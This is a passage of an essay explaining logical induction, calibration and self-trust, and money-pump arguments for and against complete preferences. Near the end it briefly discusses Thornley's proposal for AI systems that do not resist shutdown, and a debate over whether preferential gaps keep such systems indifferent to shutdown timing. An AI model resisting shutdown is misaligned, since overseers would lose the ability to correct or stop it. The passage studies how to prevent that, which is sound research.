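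Fixed credences can't pass this universal test. Suppose an agent's credence that a certain pixel of a webcam image is red is always 0.3. If the deductive process reports that the pixel is red, a trader can buy a share for 0.30 every day and gain 0.70 each time. If it reports that the pixel isn't red, the trader can sell a share every day instead. Only an agent that responds to these reports can be safe in both cases.

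If Demski's theorem is right, the choice between the two criteria matters only for agents designed for one particular deductive process, which would make Diffractor's objection much weaker. No one has published the proof yet, so the theorem is a reason for optimism but doesn't settle the question.

### Every safe price as a market price

The algorithm sets its prices by simulating a market. The researcher John Wentworth proved that one can represent any prices that meet the criterion as the prices of a market that includes every efficient trader.

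His proof adds a balancing trader, who takes the other side of every trade. If the efficient traders together want to buy 2 shares at the given price, the balancing trader sells 2, so supply equals demand at exactly the prices to be represented.

The limits on budgets matter because a balancing trader with unlimited money could make this work for any prices. The balancing trader loses whatever the others gain. If the prices are non-exploitable and the others' budgets have a finite total, their gains are limited, and the balancing trader can cover them with a finite budget. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 0.50 forever, a trader who bought a share every day would eventually bankrupt the balancing trader, and the market could no longer sustain that price.

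The theorem describes the whole class of logical inductors, which can differ only in the traders' budgets and in what the balancing trader does. Wentworth notes that an agent can be a logical inductor without simulating a market. It could calculate its prices by a quite different method, and the theorem implies that a market with matching prices would still exist.

The theorem also doesn't explain why the agent has the prices it does. If the balancing trader takes the opposite side of the others' orders at every price, supply equals demand at every price, and nothing singles out the prices meant to represent the agent's opinion. One can repair this by having the balancing trader also buy below the intended price and sell above it. Suppose the intended price is 0.20 and the other traders order 3 − 5p shares at price p. If the balancing trader orders −(3 − 5p) + (0.20 − p), the total is 0.20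 − p, which is zero only at 0.20. But someone has to write the intended price into the balancing trader's strategy, so the market reproduces the agent's opinion without explaining it.

### The criterion or the algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues generally prove that a good property follows from their criterion by describing a trader that would profit if the property failed. These proofs do not depend on how the agent calculates its prices, so they apply to any agent that meets the criterion.

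The proofs also show that how demanding the criterion is depends on which traders it includes. If the only trader were the one that orders 1 − p − q shares of A and of not-A, an agent could have credence 0.99 in a falsehood and 0.01 in its negation without being exploitable. The forecaster that repeats yesterday's outcome is in a similar position. Being safe from bettors is worth little in itself, and the criterion is demanding because it includes every strategy an efficient program can follow.

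Even then, an agent can do well against a single deductive process without learning anything. For example, a process might report, one by one, the results of coin tosses that a slow program generates. An agent with a copy of that program could be certain of every result from the start. No trader could profit from its prices for those results. But if another program had generated the tosses, the agent would have been confidently wrong about half of them.

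Demski therefore thinks that Garrabrant and colleagues should have made the universal version their standard, since an algorithm fitted to one deductive process relies on advance knowledge of that process instead of induction. Their algorithm already meets that standard because it works for any deductive process.

This seems right for a standard of belief revision. Lewis's argument for conditionalization tests an agent's plan for every piece of evidence it might receive, including evidence that never arrives. The universal version likewise tests how an agent would respond to every list of proofs or observations it might be given. Both standards apply to an agent's way of changing its mind, so its credences on one actual course of events can't show whether it meets them. But the universal version sets no deadline. An algorithm that ignored its evidence for the first million days under every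 deductive process could still fully meet it.

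## What non-exploitability guarantees about credences

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many facts about an agent's credences from the logical induction criterion. Their proofs use traders to show why each fact holds and how long an agent can keep making a mistake without violating the criterion.

### Settling on a credence

A logical inductor's credence in each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. For example, if the credence, which serves as the market price, kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60, a trader could repeatedly buy below 0.40 and sell above 0.60.

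Because orders must vary continuously with prices, the trader in the full proof changes the size of its trades gradually as the price moves. It never holds more than one share. It starts buying when the price drops below 0.45, and below 0.40 it buys as much as that limit allows. It starts selling above 0.55 and sells everything it holds above 0.60. At 0.57, for example, the price is two fifths of the way from 0.55 to 0.60, so the trader sells two fifths of its holding.

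| Day | Price | Trade | Shares held | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | buy 1 | 1 | −0.380 |
| 2 | 0.57 | sell 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.152 |
| 3 | 0.63 | sell 0.6 | 0 | +0.226 |
| 4 | 0.43 | buy 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.054 |
| 5 | 0.36 | buy 0.6 | 1 | −0.162 |
| 6 | 0.65 | sell 1 | 0 | +0.488 |

By day 6 the trader has made 0.488 in cash and holds no shares, so its profit doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true. If the price stops swinging, the trader may be left with a worthless share, but its net loss can never exceed 0.50. If the price kept swinging forever, the trader's gains would have no limit.

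### Coherence in the limit

The limiting credences obey the laws of probability, because a trader could exploit any violation by making the same bets as the classical bettor, only later. Suppose that A and B provably can't both be true, but the limits are 0.30 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.60 for "A or B". A trader waits until the proof is on the list and the prices are close to their limits, then buys "A or B" for about 0.60 and sells A and B for about 0.70 together. The payoffs cancel in every plausible world, so the trader gains about 0.10 and can repeat the trade every day.

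After some day, the prices are close enough, and some possible trading program has that day written into it, so the trader doesn't have to work out when it comes. The criterion covers every efficient program, so it is enough for the proof that such a program exists.

Coherence in the limit is a weak property by itself. An agent could have credence 1 that a slow program will output 0 and credence 1 that it will output 1, keep both credences until the program finishes, and still be coherent in the limit. Demski published an algorithm with coherent limits in 2012. With logical induction, many credences also become reasonable long before the deductive process settles the question.

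### Learning before the proof arrives

Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. No single proof covers all inputs, but running the program on any one input proves the claim for that input. Say the proof for input 1 arrives on day 1, for input 2 on day 10, for input 3 on day 100, and so on. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor's credence on day n in the claim about input n still approaches 1 as n grows. By day 20, the inductor might be nearly certain of the claim about input 20, whose proof won't arrive until day 10¹⁹.

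The trader that enforces this looks at the price of the n-th claim on day n. If the price is below 0.95, the trader buys a share, holds it until the proof arrives, and only then looks for another. Every purchase gains at least 0.05, and the trader never has more than 1 at risk. If the price were below 0.95 on infinitely many days, the trader would exploit the market. The same argument works for any threshold below 1.

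The result holds for every sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down, however hard they are to prove. The pairing of claim n with day n is arbitrary. The odd-numbered and even-numbered claims each form such a sequence, so the agent eventually learns at least two claims a day, and by similar reasoning three or a hundred.

The agent also learns how claims are related before it knows which are true. By day n, its credences in the slow program's three possible outputs on input n (0, 1 and 2) come to add up to about 1. If they kept adding up to 0.90, a trader could buy all three shares for 0.90 and wait for one to pay 1. If exactly three out of every seven claims are true, the agent's credences in each group of seven will come to add up to about 3, even if it can't tell which three are true. This is a form of approximate coherence, although no theorem gives the day on which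 it begins.

### Frequencies and calibration

Some sequences of claims have no pattern that an efficient program can use. For example, the n-th claim might be that the digit of π in the position given by the n-th value of the Ackermann function is a 7. This function grows so fast that nobody could compute more than the first few of these digits. Suppose a tenth of them are 7s, and no efficient method, even one that consults the agent's own prices, can pick out a group with a different frequency. Then the agent's credence in the n-th claim on day n approaches 0.1.

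If the price instead fell to 0.05 infinitely often, a trader could buy each time and gain about 0.05 per share on average, because about one share in ten would pay 1. To limit its risk, the trader keeps track of which claims the deductive process has settled and never has more than one share's worth of unsettled bets. A similar trader would sell if the price kept rising to 0.15. Efficient bettors therefore force the agent to have a credence of 0.1 in a remote digit, even though a bettor with a larger computer could exploit that credence.

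Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor is calibrated in the following sense. Among the claims in a sequence that it gives credence of about 0.8 on the day it considers them, the fraction that are true converges to about 0.8, if it converges at all. If the fraction were 0.7, a trader could keep selling bets at 0.80 and gain 0.10 per bet on average. The boundary of "about 0.8" has to be gradual, so that a claim near the edge counts only in part. Because of this condition, the theorem is consistent with Dawid's sequence, in which an event happens exactly when its forecast is below 0.5.

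The qualification matters because the fraction may never converge. Suppose claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the claims in each block are all true or all false depending on whether some remote digit of π is even. An agent that can't compute the digit should have credence 0.5 in each claim. But if the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90 percent of the claims are true by the end of it, and if the next block is false, the figure drops to 10 percent or less by the end of that one. The agent's credences are right, but most of the time they are far from the fraction of claims that have been true so far. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the average credence repeatedly comes close to this fraction. The two stay close if an efficient program can work out how each claim turned out before the agent has to judge the next.

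Calibration is also easy to fake. A forecaster whose "80 percent" claims have come true too rarely can raise the rate to 80 percent by giving credence 0.8 to a few things she is sure of. Logical inductors satisfy a stronger condition that prevents this. If an efficient program selects claims by a rule that varies continuously with the agent's prices, and the average error on those claims converges, then it converges to zero.

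### Claims that stay open

If a sentence can be neither proved nor disproved, a logical inductor's limiting credence in it is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards 0, a trader could exploit it by buying shares at ever lower prices, as the trader did when the price halved every day.

This credence also has a lower bound. If the shortest program that prints the sentence is k bits long, the limiting credence is at least C × 2⁻ᵏ, where C is a positive constant that depends on the agent but not on the sentence. A sentence that needs 10 more bits than another may therefore end up with a credence about a thousand times smaller.

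The agent's beliefs about Peano arithmetic illustrate the property. If the axioms are consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the agent becomes nearly certain by day n that no contradiction has a proof of f(n) symbols or fewer. But its credence that the axioms are consistent, with no limit on proof length, never approaches 1, because the axioms can't prove their own consistency.

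Someone who shares Gaifman's view that instances should eventually make us certain of a generalization will find this too cautious. The best reason for the caution is that it lets the agent take on new assumptions. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor's credences on a sentence produces a logical inductor for the original theory plus that sentence. If the agent's credence in a consistent sentence had gone to 0, its credences conditional on that sentence would be no guide to what to believe if the sentence were true.

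This result means that an agent can safely form its credences by conditioning a logical inductor on what it has learned. But the criterion doesn't require conditionalization in the sense of adopting yesterday's conditional credences when the evidence arrives today, because the agent has had another day to reason since then.

### Trusting later credences

A logical inductor satisfies a weakened form of reflection that Garrabrant and colleagues call self-trust. Roughly,

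P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

For example, given that its later credence in φ will be above 0.9, the agent's credence in φ now should be at least about 0.9. Reflection applies to each proposition separately and demands an exact match. Self-trust applies to sequences of sentences, with an error that shrinks over time, and sets only a lower limit. (The agent's present credence also comes to match its expected later credence, again approximately and in the long run.)

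A variant of van Fraassen's bet shows how an agent that violates self-trust can lose money. Let L be the claim that the agent's credence in φ will be above 0.9 on some later day. Suppose the agent has credence 0.50 in L and 0.30 in "φ and L", so its credence in φ given L is only 0.60. A trader buys one share of "φ and L" for 0.30 and sells 0.6 shares of L, also for 0.30. If L is false, these shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. If L is true, the trader owes 0.60 but can sell a share of φ for more than 0.90, a gain of more than 0.30. Its share of "φ and L" covers whatever it then owes on φ.

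The principle has to be weaker than reflection because some sentences refer to the agent's own credences. Let G be the sentence "my credence in G on day 100 will be below 0.5". Reflection requires the agent to have credence 0.5 in G given that its credence on day 100 will be exactly 0.5, but in that case G is false. An agent that obeyed reflection and gave this case positive credence would therefore put a positive price on the contradiction "G is true and my credence in it on day 100 will be exactly 0.5". A trader could sell it bets on that sentence without risk, so a non-exploitable agent that gives the case positive credence has to violate reflection.

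Self-trust avoids the conflict because its condition, like a trader's order, takes effect gradually around the threshold. A logical inductor gives G almost no credence given that its later credence in G will be exactly 0.5. But it gives G a credence of about 0.5 given only that its later credence will be extremely close to 0.5, because it can't predict which side of 0.5 that credence will fall on.

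Consider a series of sentences, one for each day, each true exactly when the agent's credence in it that day is below 0.8. Over time, the agent's credence in each new day's sentence gets closer to 0.8, but no efficient trader can predict which side of 0.8 it will fall on.

The self-trust theorem concerns an agent whose later credences belong to the same non-exploitable sequence as its present ones. An agent that a drug kept misleading forever would not have such a sequence. The theorem therefore doesn't support trusting one's later credences regardless of their source. The woman who may be drugged tonight, for example, would be foolish to trust tomorrow's credence about flying.

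### A coin the prior leaves out

Conditionalization doesn't guarantee convergence or calibration. In an example of Demski's, a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses: that it lands heads 1/3 of the time, or 2/3 of the time. The agent starts with equal credence in each and conditionalizes on every toss. Heads is twice as likely on the second hypothesis as on the first, so each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them. The agent's credences therefore depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails.

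| Heads minus tails | Credence in the 2/3 hypothesis | Credence in heads on the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.001 | 0.334 |
| −2 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.666 |

With a fair coin, the lead moves at random and eventually passes every number, positive and negative. The agent's credence in the 2/3 hypothesis therefore swings between almost 0 and almost 1 forever. After 10,000 tosses, the lead is typically several dozen in one direction or the other, so the agent is usually almost certain of one of two false hypotheses.

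A trader can buy a bet on the 2/3 hypothesis at 0.20, sell it at 0.80 and repeat this forever. Another trader can sell bets on heads whenever the price is at least 0.60 and gain at least 0.10 per toss on average. The agent is also badly calibrated, since only about half of the tosses to which it gives credence 2/3 land heads.

A Bayesian can reply that the agent's prior gives this world probability 0. The agent is certain that the share of heads will approach 1/3 or 2/3, and that its credence in the true hypothesis will approach 1. When the price is 0.20, the agent thinks there is only a 1/4 chance that it will ever reach 0.80. It therefore considers buying at 0.20 a fair bet for the trader, with a 1/4 chance of gaining 0.60 and a 3/4 chance of losing 0.20. The trader isn't sure to profit, so this isn't a Dutch book, and the agent meets the classical standard.

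Dawid proved a general result of this kind in 1982. A Bayesian who forecasts events one at a time, learning each outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain that her forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. The same holds for any subset of the events that she selects without looking ahead. The theorem explains why a coherent agent can't plan for its own miscalibration, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will be calibrated. The agent with the two hypotheses satisfies the theorem's conditions and is certain that it will be calibrated, but it is mistaken.

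The Bayesian has therefore shown that conditionalization works in every world the prior takes seriously, apart from a set of cases with probability zero. The logical induction theorems don't depend on what the agent initially takes seriously. A universal algorithm such as the one that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed converges whatever the deductive process reports. If a program generates coin tosses that no efficient method can distinguish from fair ones, a logical inductor's credence in heads approaches 0.5. (The theorems assume that a program generates the reports, so they don't directly cover a physically random coin. Garrabrant and colleagues believe one could extend the construction to include random bits.)

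A Bayesian could respond by widening the prior, but would still depend on the prior including the truth. Adding the hypothesis that the coin is fair would handle this coin, but not one whose tosses come in ever longer runs of heads and tails. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every pattern a program can produce, but no program can compute it. In the limit, a logical inductor is at least as open-minded, giving any string of observations at least as much credence as Solomonoff's prior does, up to a constant factor. Its credences on any given day are computable, but they are not guaranteed to be safe from traders that need more than polynomial time, so it may miss patterns that only those traders could exploit.

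### Disagreement between inductors

Two logical inductors with the same deductive process end up agreeing about every sentence that the process settles, but they can disagree forever about the others. Suppose a sentence b never appears in the process's output, so neither inductor ever gets evidence about it, and the first inductor's credence in b converges to 0.3. We can build a second agent by swapping b and not-b throughout the first agent's prices. A trader that exploited the second agent could exploit the first by making the same swap in its orders. So the second agent is also a logical inductor, and its credence in b converges to 0.7.

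When events are settled, forecasters who keep disagreeing can lose money to a bettor. Vovk's work on the merging of opinions concerns two forecasters who predict the same series of events and learn each outcome before the next forecast. Suppose one always gives a probability of 0.4 and the other always 0.6. A bettor opens an account with each forecaster, puts one unit of money in each account, and bets as if the probability were 0.5.

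| | Account with the 0.4 forecaster | Account with the 0.6 forecaster | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | × 1.25 | × 0.83 | × 1.04 |
| Event doesn't happen | × 0.83 | × 1.25 | × 1.04 |

The product of the two accounts grows by about 4 percent with each event, whatever the outcome. After 500 events, at least one account must hold more than 20,000, although the bettor never risked more than the 1 she put into each. If neither forecaster is exploitable, their forecasts can't stay this far apart.

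The argument requires a bettor who can see both sets of forecasts. A trader that bets against one logical inductor may not have time to calculate the other's prices, so the argument doesn't carry over directly. It also doesn't apply to sentences that are never settled. Self-trust doesn't help, since it concerns only an agent's own later credences. Demski has argued that one inductor can come to trust another on empirical matters, but he relies on an unpublished theorem. Until someone publishes a proof, it is safer to treat trust between inductors as an open question.

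### The long run and a finite life

A guarantee about the limit does not constrain a person's credences during her lifetime, since the criterion ignores any finite number of bad days. If she lives for 30,000 days, she could be incoherent and wildly inaccurate on all of them and still meet the criterion.

The trader that bets on the slow program can wait a very long time between profits. It buys the third claim on day 3 and collects its profit of 0.05 on day 100. If it then finds the hundredth claim underpriced, it must wait until day 10⁹⁹ for its next 0.05. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a cleverer trader could profit faster. But when they say an agent learns something in a "timely manner", they mean that its error on day n eventually stays below any given margin, with no limit on how long that takes.

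Bayesian results such as Dawid's also concern the long run, but a Bayesian has to obey the laws of probability every day, while a logical inductor doesn't have to obey them on any particular day. A better defense of the criterion is that an agent which fails it will keep making a mistake that an efficient program can profit from, however long the agent runs. Failing is therefore a good reason to reject a method of forming beliefs, but passing isn't a reason to trust one, because a method can pass and still be useless for the first billion years.

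The best reply relies on the algorithm rather than the criterion, because the algorithm limits each trader's winnings from the first day on. Suppose the trader that buys below 0.45 and sells above 0.55 comes first on the algorithm's list. It never loses more than 0.50, so the copy with a budget of 1 can make all its trades. That copy has a weight of 1/4, which keeps its winnings below 12. The trader gains at least 0.10 each time the price falls below 0.40 and then rises above 0.60, so the price can complete fewer than 120 such swings in total. Someone with a finite life could use this guarantee, at least if the swings come quickly enough for 120 of them to fit into that life.

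The guarantee is useful only against traders near the top of the list, but it suggests how to answer the objection. One could set a limit on each trader's winnings in advance, with the lowest limits for the simplest strategies, instead of requiring that the winnings eventually stop growing. An agent could then violate the standard within its lifetime, and someone could detect the violation from its prices and the outcomes. The forecasters that Perdomo and Recht describe already have guarantees of this kind against small classes of bettors. Nobody has yet shown how low the limits could be for an agent that reasons about mathematics in general and has to run on a real computer.

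## What non-exploitability guarantees about preferences

Betting arguments assume that an agent wants the payoffs, values them in proportion to their size, and cares as much about a dollar tomorrow as a dollar today. The last assumption matters in the medical example, where the agent that planned to move to 0.6 in effect lends the bettor 0.90 today and gets back 0.80 tomorrow, whatever the test shows. If the agent has an urgent bill to pay tomorrow, and a dollar then is worth two today to the agent, it has exchanged 0.90 for the equivalent of 1.60.

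An agent with these preferences would ask different prices for the bets, but the argument does not count against the preferences themselves. Thornley (2023) observes in *There are no coherence theorems* that Dutch book arguments constrain only credences. Testing preferences requires a money pump, which is a series of trades that are each acceptable by the agent's preferences but leave the agent with something worse than it started with.

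### Preferences that form a circle

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells the first published example of a money pump, from 1955. A university has offered you a full professorship at $5,000 a year. You would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. You prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and you prefer the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, you have lost $60 and hold the contract you started with, so the dean can repeat the process.

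If you know all three offers are coming, you can avoid this by reasoning backwards. You would accept the last change, so taking the associate contract would lead you back to the full professorship with $60 less. You prefer the assistant's job to that, so you stop after the first change.

Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz therefore rearranged the offers in 2020. You hold the full professorship and know the whole sequence in advance.

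| Offer | If you accept | If you decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full professorship, minus $20 | Go to offer 2 |
| 2 | Associate professorship | Go to offer 3 |
| 3 | Assistant professorship | Full professorship |

At the third offer, you would take the assistant professorship. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between the associate professorship and the assistant professorship, and you would take the associate professorship. This makes the first offer effectively a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship. You pay the $20, although you could have kept your contract for free by declining all three offers.

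Some critics of backward reasoning ask why an agent that has made an irrational choice should expect to choose rationally later. This pump largely avoids the problem because the agent's first choice ends the sequence. Gustafsson needs to assume only that the agent stays rational, and expects to stay rational, as long as it has made no mistakes.

You could protect yourself by resolving to decline every offer. But when the third offer came, you would have to keep the full professorship while preferring the assistant's job, and Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against your overall preference. You could also change your preferences, but he replies that if you must do that to be safe, the argument against your original preferences has succeeded.

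### The case for expected utility

Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend expected utility theory. On this theory, a rational agent acts as if it assigned each outcome a number, called its utility, and preferred the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
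- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is the same.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

Gustafsson finds a money pump for agents that violate completeness, one for transitivity and one for independence. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. For example, an agent that violates continuity may pay a fixed sum to remove a tiny chance of a terrible outcome, however tiny the chance becomes, so it pays for what it was almost certain to get anyway.

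As Thornley stresses, exploitation isn't part of the theorem. Money-pump arguments connect the two, and they depend on assumptions about how a rational agent makes a series of choices. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so his case for expected utility depends on the money pump for completeness.

### Options that are not ranked

Suppose you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer either one to the other. You might be indifferent, as you would be between two pots of ten dollars. Thornley suggests testing for indifference by adding a dollar to one option. You would then prefer the pot with the extra dollar, but you may still have no preference between the egg and the album. In that case you have a preferential gap, which means you neither rank the two options nor consider them equally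 good. Preferences with such gaps are incomplete.

Ruth Chang described a simple pump against them in 1997. You hold the egg, and a dealer offers you the album for it. The album isn't worse by your preferences, so you might accept. He then offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar. The egg minus a dollar isn't worse than the album either, so you might accept again. If you do, you end up with the egg and a dollar less than you started with.

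Unlike the professor, you could have declined either trade without acting against your preferences. If you had stopped at the album, the dealer would only have swapped one object for another. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, and builds a longer pump in which you again start with the egg but can't decline without acting against your preferences.

| Offer | If you accept | If you decline |
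|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg, minus $1 | Go to offer 2 |
| 2 | Egg, minus $2 | Go to offer 3 |
| 3 | Album | Go to offer 4 |
| 4 | Album, minus $1 | Egg |

This pump works if you are cautious, in the sense that you accept an offer when declining it might lead to something worse and can't lead to anything better. At the fourth offer, you might take the album minus $1 or keep the egg. Declining the third could therefore leave you with something worse than the album, and couldn't leave you with anything you prefer to it, so you would accept the third offer and get the album. At the second, you might take the egg minus $2 or decline and go on to get the album. Declining the first offer could therefore cost you an extra dollar, and couldn't get you anything you prefer to the egg minus $1. So you accept the first offer and pay $1, although you could have kept the egg for free by declining all four.

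### Remembering what you turned down

You can block these pumps by following Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. In Chang's pump, once you have traded the egg for the album, you refuse to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar.

The policy also defeats the longer pump. By the fourth offer you have turned down the album, so you refuse the album minus $1 and keep the egg. By the second offer you have turned down the egg minus $1, so you refuse the egg minus $2. Declining the first offer can now lead only to the egg or the album, so the cautious choice is to decline.

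Thornley also argues that the policy never makes you act against a preference. Suppose you had two options left, and the policy forbade the one you prefer because it is worse than some option X that you turned down earlier. The other option is worse than the one you prefer, so by transitivity it is also worse than X. But an agent that could foresee being left with these two options would never have given up X.

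The proof needs strict preferences to be transitive. Suppose you prefer A to B and B to C, but have a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, you take C, then pay a penny to swap it for B and another penny to swap B for A. You have paid two cents for something you could have had for free. The policy would prevent this only by making you refuse to swap C for B, even though you prefer B. It therefore protects agents with gaps, but not agents whose strict preferences are not transitive.

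*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns the idea into a general rule of choice. The agent considers the plans still open to it, discards any that are worse than another, and avoids any that were worse than a plan available earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or gives up a sure gain, even when chance affects what happens. Under certainty, the proofs require only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, so the preferences need not be transitive. Without the memory of earlier options, however, one standard form of backward reasoning fails to protect agents with gaps in their preferences.

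Gustafsson anticipates this defence. By the fourth offer, the album at full value is no longer available. Your earlier chance to take it is a sunk cost, and he sees nothing irrational in taking the album minus a dollar when you don't prefer the egg. If that choice is rationally permissible, the cautious agent has to take it into account at earlier offers, and the money pump works again.

A defender can accept that rationality permits the choice. The policy doesn't require the agent to believe that past refusals make an option worse. When the agent has to pick between options it doesn't rank, it can use its record of refusals, just as it could use a coin. If it knows that it will do so, it has no reason to pay the dealer in advance. Gustafsson may still have shown that rational agents ought to have complete preferences, if one shares his view that only the options still available should bear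 on what is rational. But non-exploitability doesn't guarantee completeness, because an agent can have gaps in its preferences, follow this policy and never lose to a money pump.

To get this protection, a bounded agent has to remember what it turned down. The proof that the policy never conflicts with the agent's preferences also assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming and can reason backward from the last one. An agent that can't do this may lose money even if its preferences aren't faulty, as Thornley acknowledges.

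### Acting as if preferences were complete

John Wentworth defended incomplete preferences in "Why Subagents?" (2019). He described an agent with such preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function and can veto any trade. He argued that a market of traders works in a similar way, and that such a system can be safe from exploitation without maximizing a utility function.

He later changed his mind, crediting an argument by Nate Soares. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the committee misses gains its members could secure by making a contract. In their example, two friends called John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

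| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Suppose they expect 20 chances to make the first swap and 40 to make the second. They could sign a contract under which John gives up his veto and a coin toss decides whether David gives up his. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, 20 mushroom pizzas have in effect become pepperoni, and each friend gains 20 units of utility.

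Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them. They list several weaknesses in their argument, including that the system's members are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract, and that the members have to agree about which offers are likely.

A single agent whose preferences consist of whatever John and David agree on wouldn't need a contract. If it considers whole plans, it can see that refusing every anchovy swap is worse than the plan in the contract, and Petersen's rule would exclude that refusal. But its behaviour would then look like that of an agent with complete preferences, because the plan in the contract is also best for someone who gives David's utilities twice the weight of John's. The weighted averages are 1.33 for mushroom and 2.33 for both pepperoni and anchovy, so this person always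 swaps mushroom for anchovy and is indifferent to swapping anchovy for pepperoni.

When an agent follows the shared preferences of a finite committee and its plans can include random choices, any plan that can't be improved for every member at once maximizes some weighted average of the members' utilities. In a single decision problem that the agent fully foresees, its choices are therefore always compatible with complete preferences.

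Petersen answers that being compatible with those preferences isn't the same as having them. A mule that can't rank hay and water arbitrarily sets off towards the hay. Once it is walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't acquired a preference for hay. An agent that takes the album over the egg plus a dollar might do the opposite if it faced the same choice again, so its first choice doesn't reveal a ranking.

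In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that the agent still completes its preferences, only at the start, because it picks a plan and from then on behaves as if they were complete. The disagreement matters to them because of Thornley's proposal for AI systems that don't resist being switched off. Such a system would have gaps in its preferences between outcomes that differ in when it shuts down, and so no reason to influence the timing. Wentworth cares about what the system does with the switch, and Petersen about which plans it considers acceptable at the outset. Petersen adds that the gaps alone don't make a system safe to shut down, and that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions.

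Gaps can also close in practice when the agent gets offers it hadn't thought of. Suppose you refused to trade the album for the egg plus a dollar, expecting no further offers. Someone now offers you the plain egg for the album. You don't rank the two, but the egg is worse than something you turned down, so the policy forbids the swap, as if you preferred the album. Petersen proves a limit on this effect for cases without chance events. If the options fall into classes, such as eggs and albums, and the agent can rank options within each class but not across classes, at least one option from each class remains open to arbitrary choice.

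Avoiding sure losses also leaves open how an agent with gaps in her preferences should compare gambles. Suppose one gamble gives you the egg plus a dollar on heads and the album on tails, while another gives you the album on heads and the plain egg on tails. However the coin lands, you don't rank the two prizes against each other. Yet both gambles offer an even chance of the album or an egg, and the first adds a dollar to the egg. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, examine a principle that ranks gambles by the chances they give of various outcomes. Comparing the gambles that way favours the first. But taking the second doesn't give you a sure loss, because you never end up with something worse than the first would have given you.

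### What counts as the same outcome

Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that almost any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, the professor who keeps paying the dean maximizes a function that assigns 1 to every history in which she pays whenever he asks and 0 to every other history. So saying that a non-exploitable agent maximizes utility tells us little unless we limit what its utility can depend on.

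Gustafsson faces the same difficulty. If "the full professorship after a pointless round of swaps" counts as a different outcome from the full professorship, the professor didn't end up with a worse version of what she had, and her preferences may not form a circle. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them.

This rule depends on a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about. Gustafsson discusses Mark Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. If outcomes are distinguished only by who gets the treat, she violates expected utility theory, under which a gamble can't be better than all of its possible outcomes. Gustafsson resolves the case by counting a fair win as a different outcome from an unfair one. But he doesn't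 let an agent count "having been money pumped" as a bad feature of an outcome, because he thinks it irrational to care about that for its own sake. Both judgements are defensible, but neither follows from the fact that a dealer can make money from the agent.

### Tastes that change

The professor's preferences stay the same throughout. Suppose instead that every morning you prefer tea for tomorrow's breakfast, and every evening you prefer coffee. You start the day with a coffee voucher. In the morning you pay 10 cents to swap it for a tea voucher, and in the evening you pay 10 cents to swap back. You end the day with a coffee voucher, as you began, but with 20 cents less.

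If you couldn't have predicted the change in your tastes, this doesn't count against you. The dealer either took a risk or knew more about your future tastes than you did, like the bettor who has already seen the coin. If you did foresee the change, you planned badly, because you should have known that you would undo the morning's trade by evening and declined it.

But planning doesn't always prevent a loss. Say you start with the tea voucher, and you know that this evening you will pay the dealer 10 cents to swap it for coffee. This morning he offers to stay away for 5 cents. If you refuse, you'll end up with coffee and 10 cents less, which by your morning tastes is worse than tea and 5 cents less, so you pay. But you could have kept the tea voucher for free, and even by your evening tastes that would have been better than paying 5 cents to keep it.

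Brian Hedden compares losses over time to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each choose sensibly and end up with a result that is worse for both. Gustafsson replies that this comparison doesn't excuse the agents in his pumps, because their earlier and later selves have the same preferences and so don't conflict. That reply is convincing for the professor but not for you, because your morning and evening selves have different preferences. Your morning self pays 5 cents to thwart your evening self, much as one business might pay to block another. The conflict costs you money, but that doesn't show that either taste is mistaken or that you planned badly. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in revising one's preferences.

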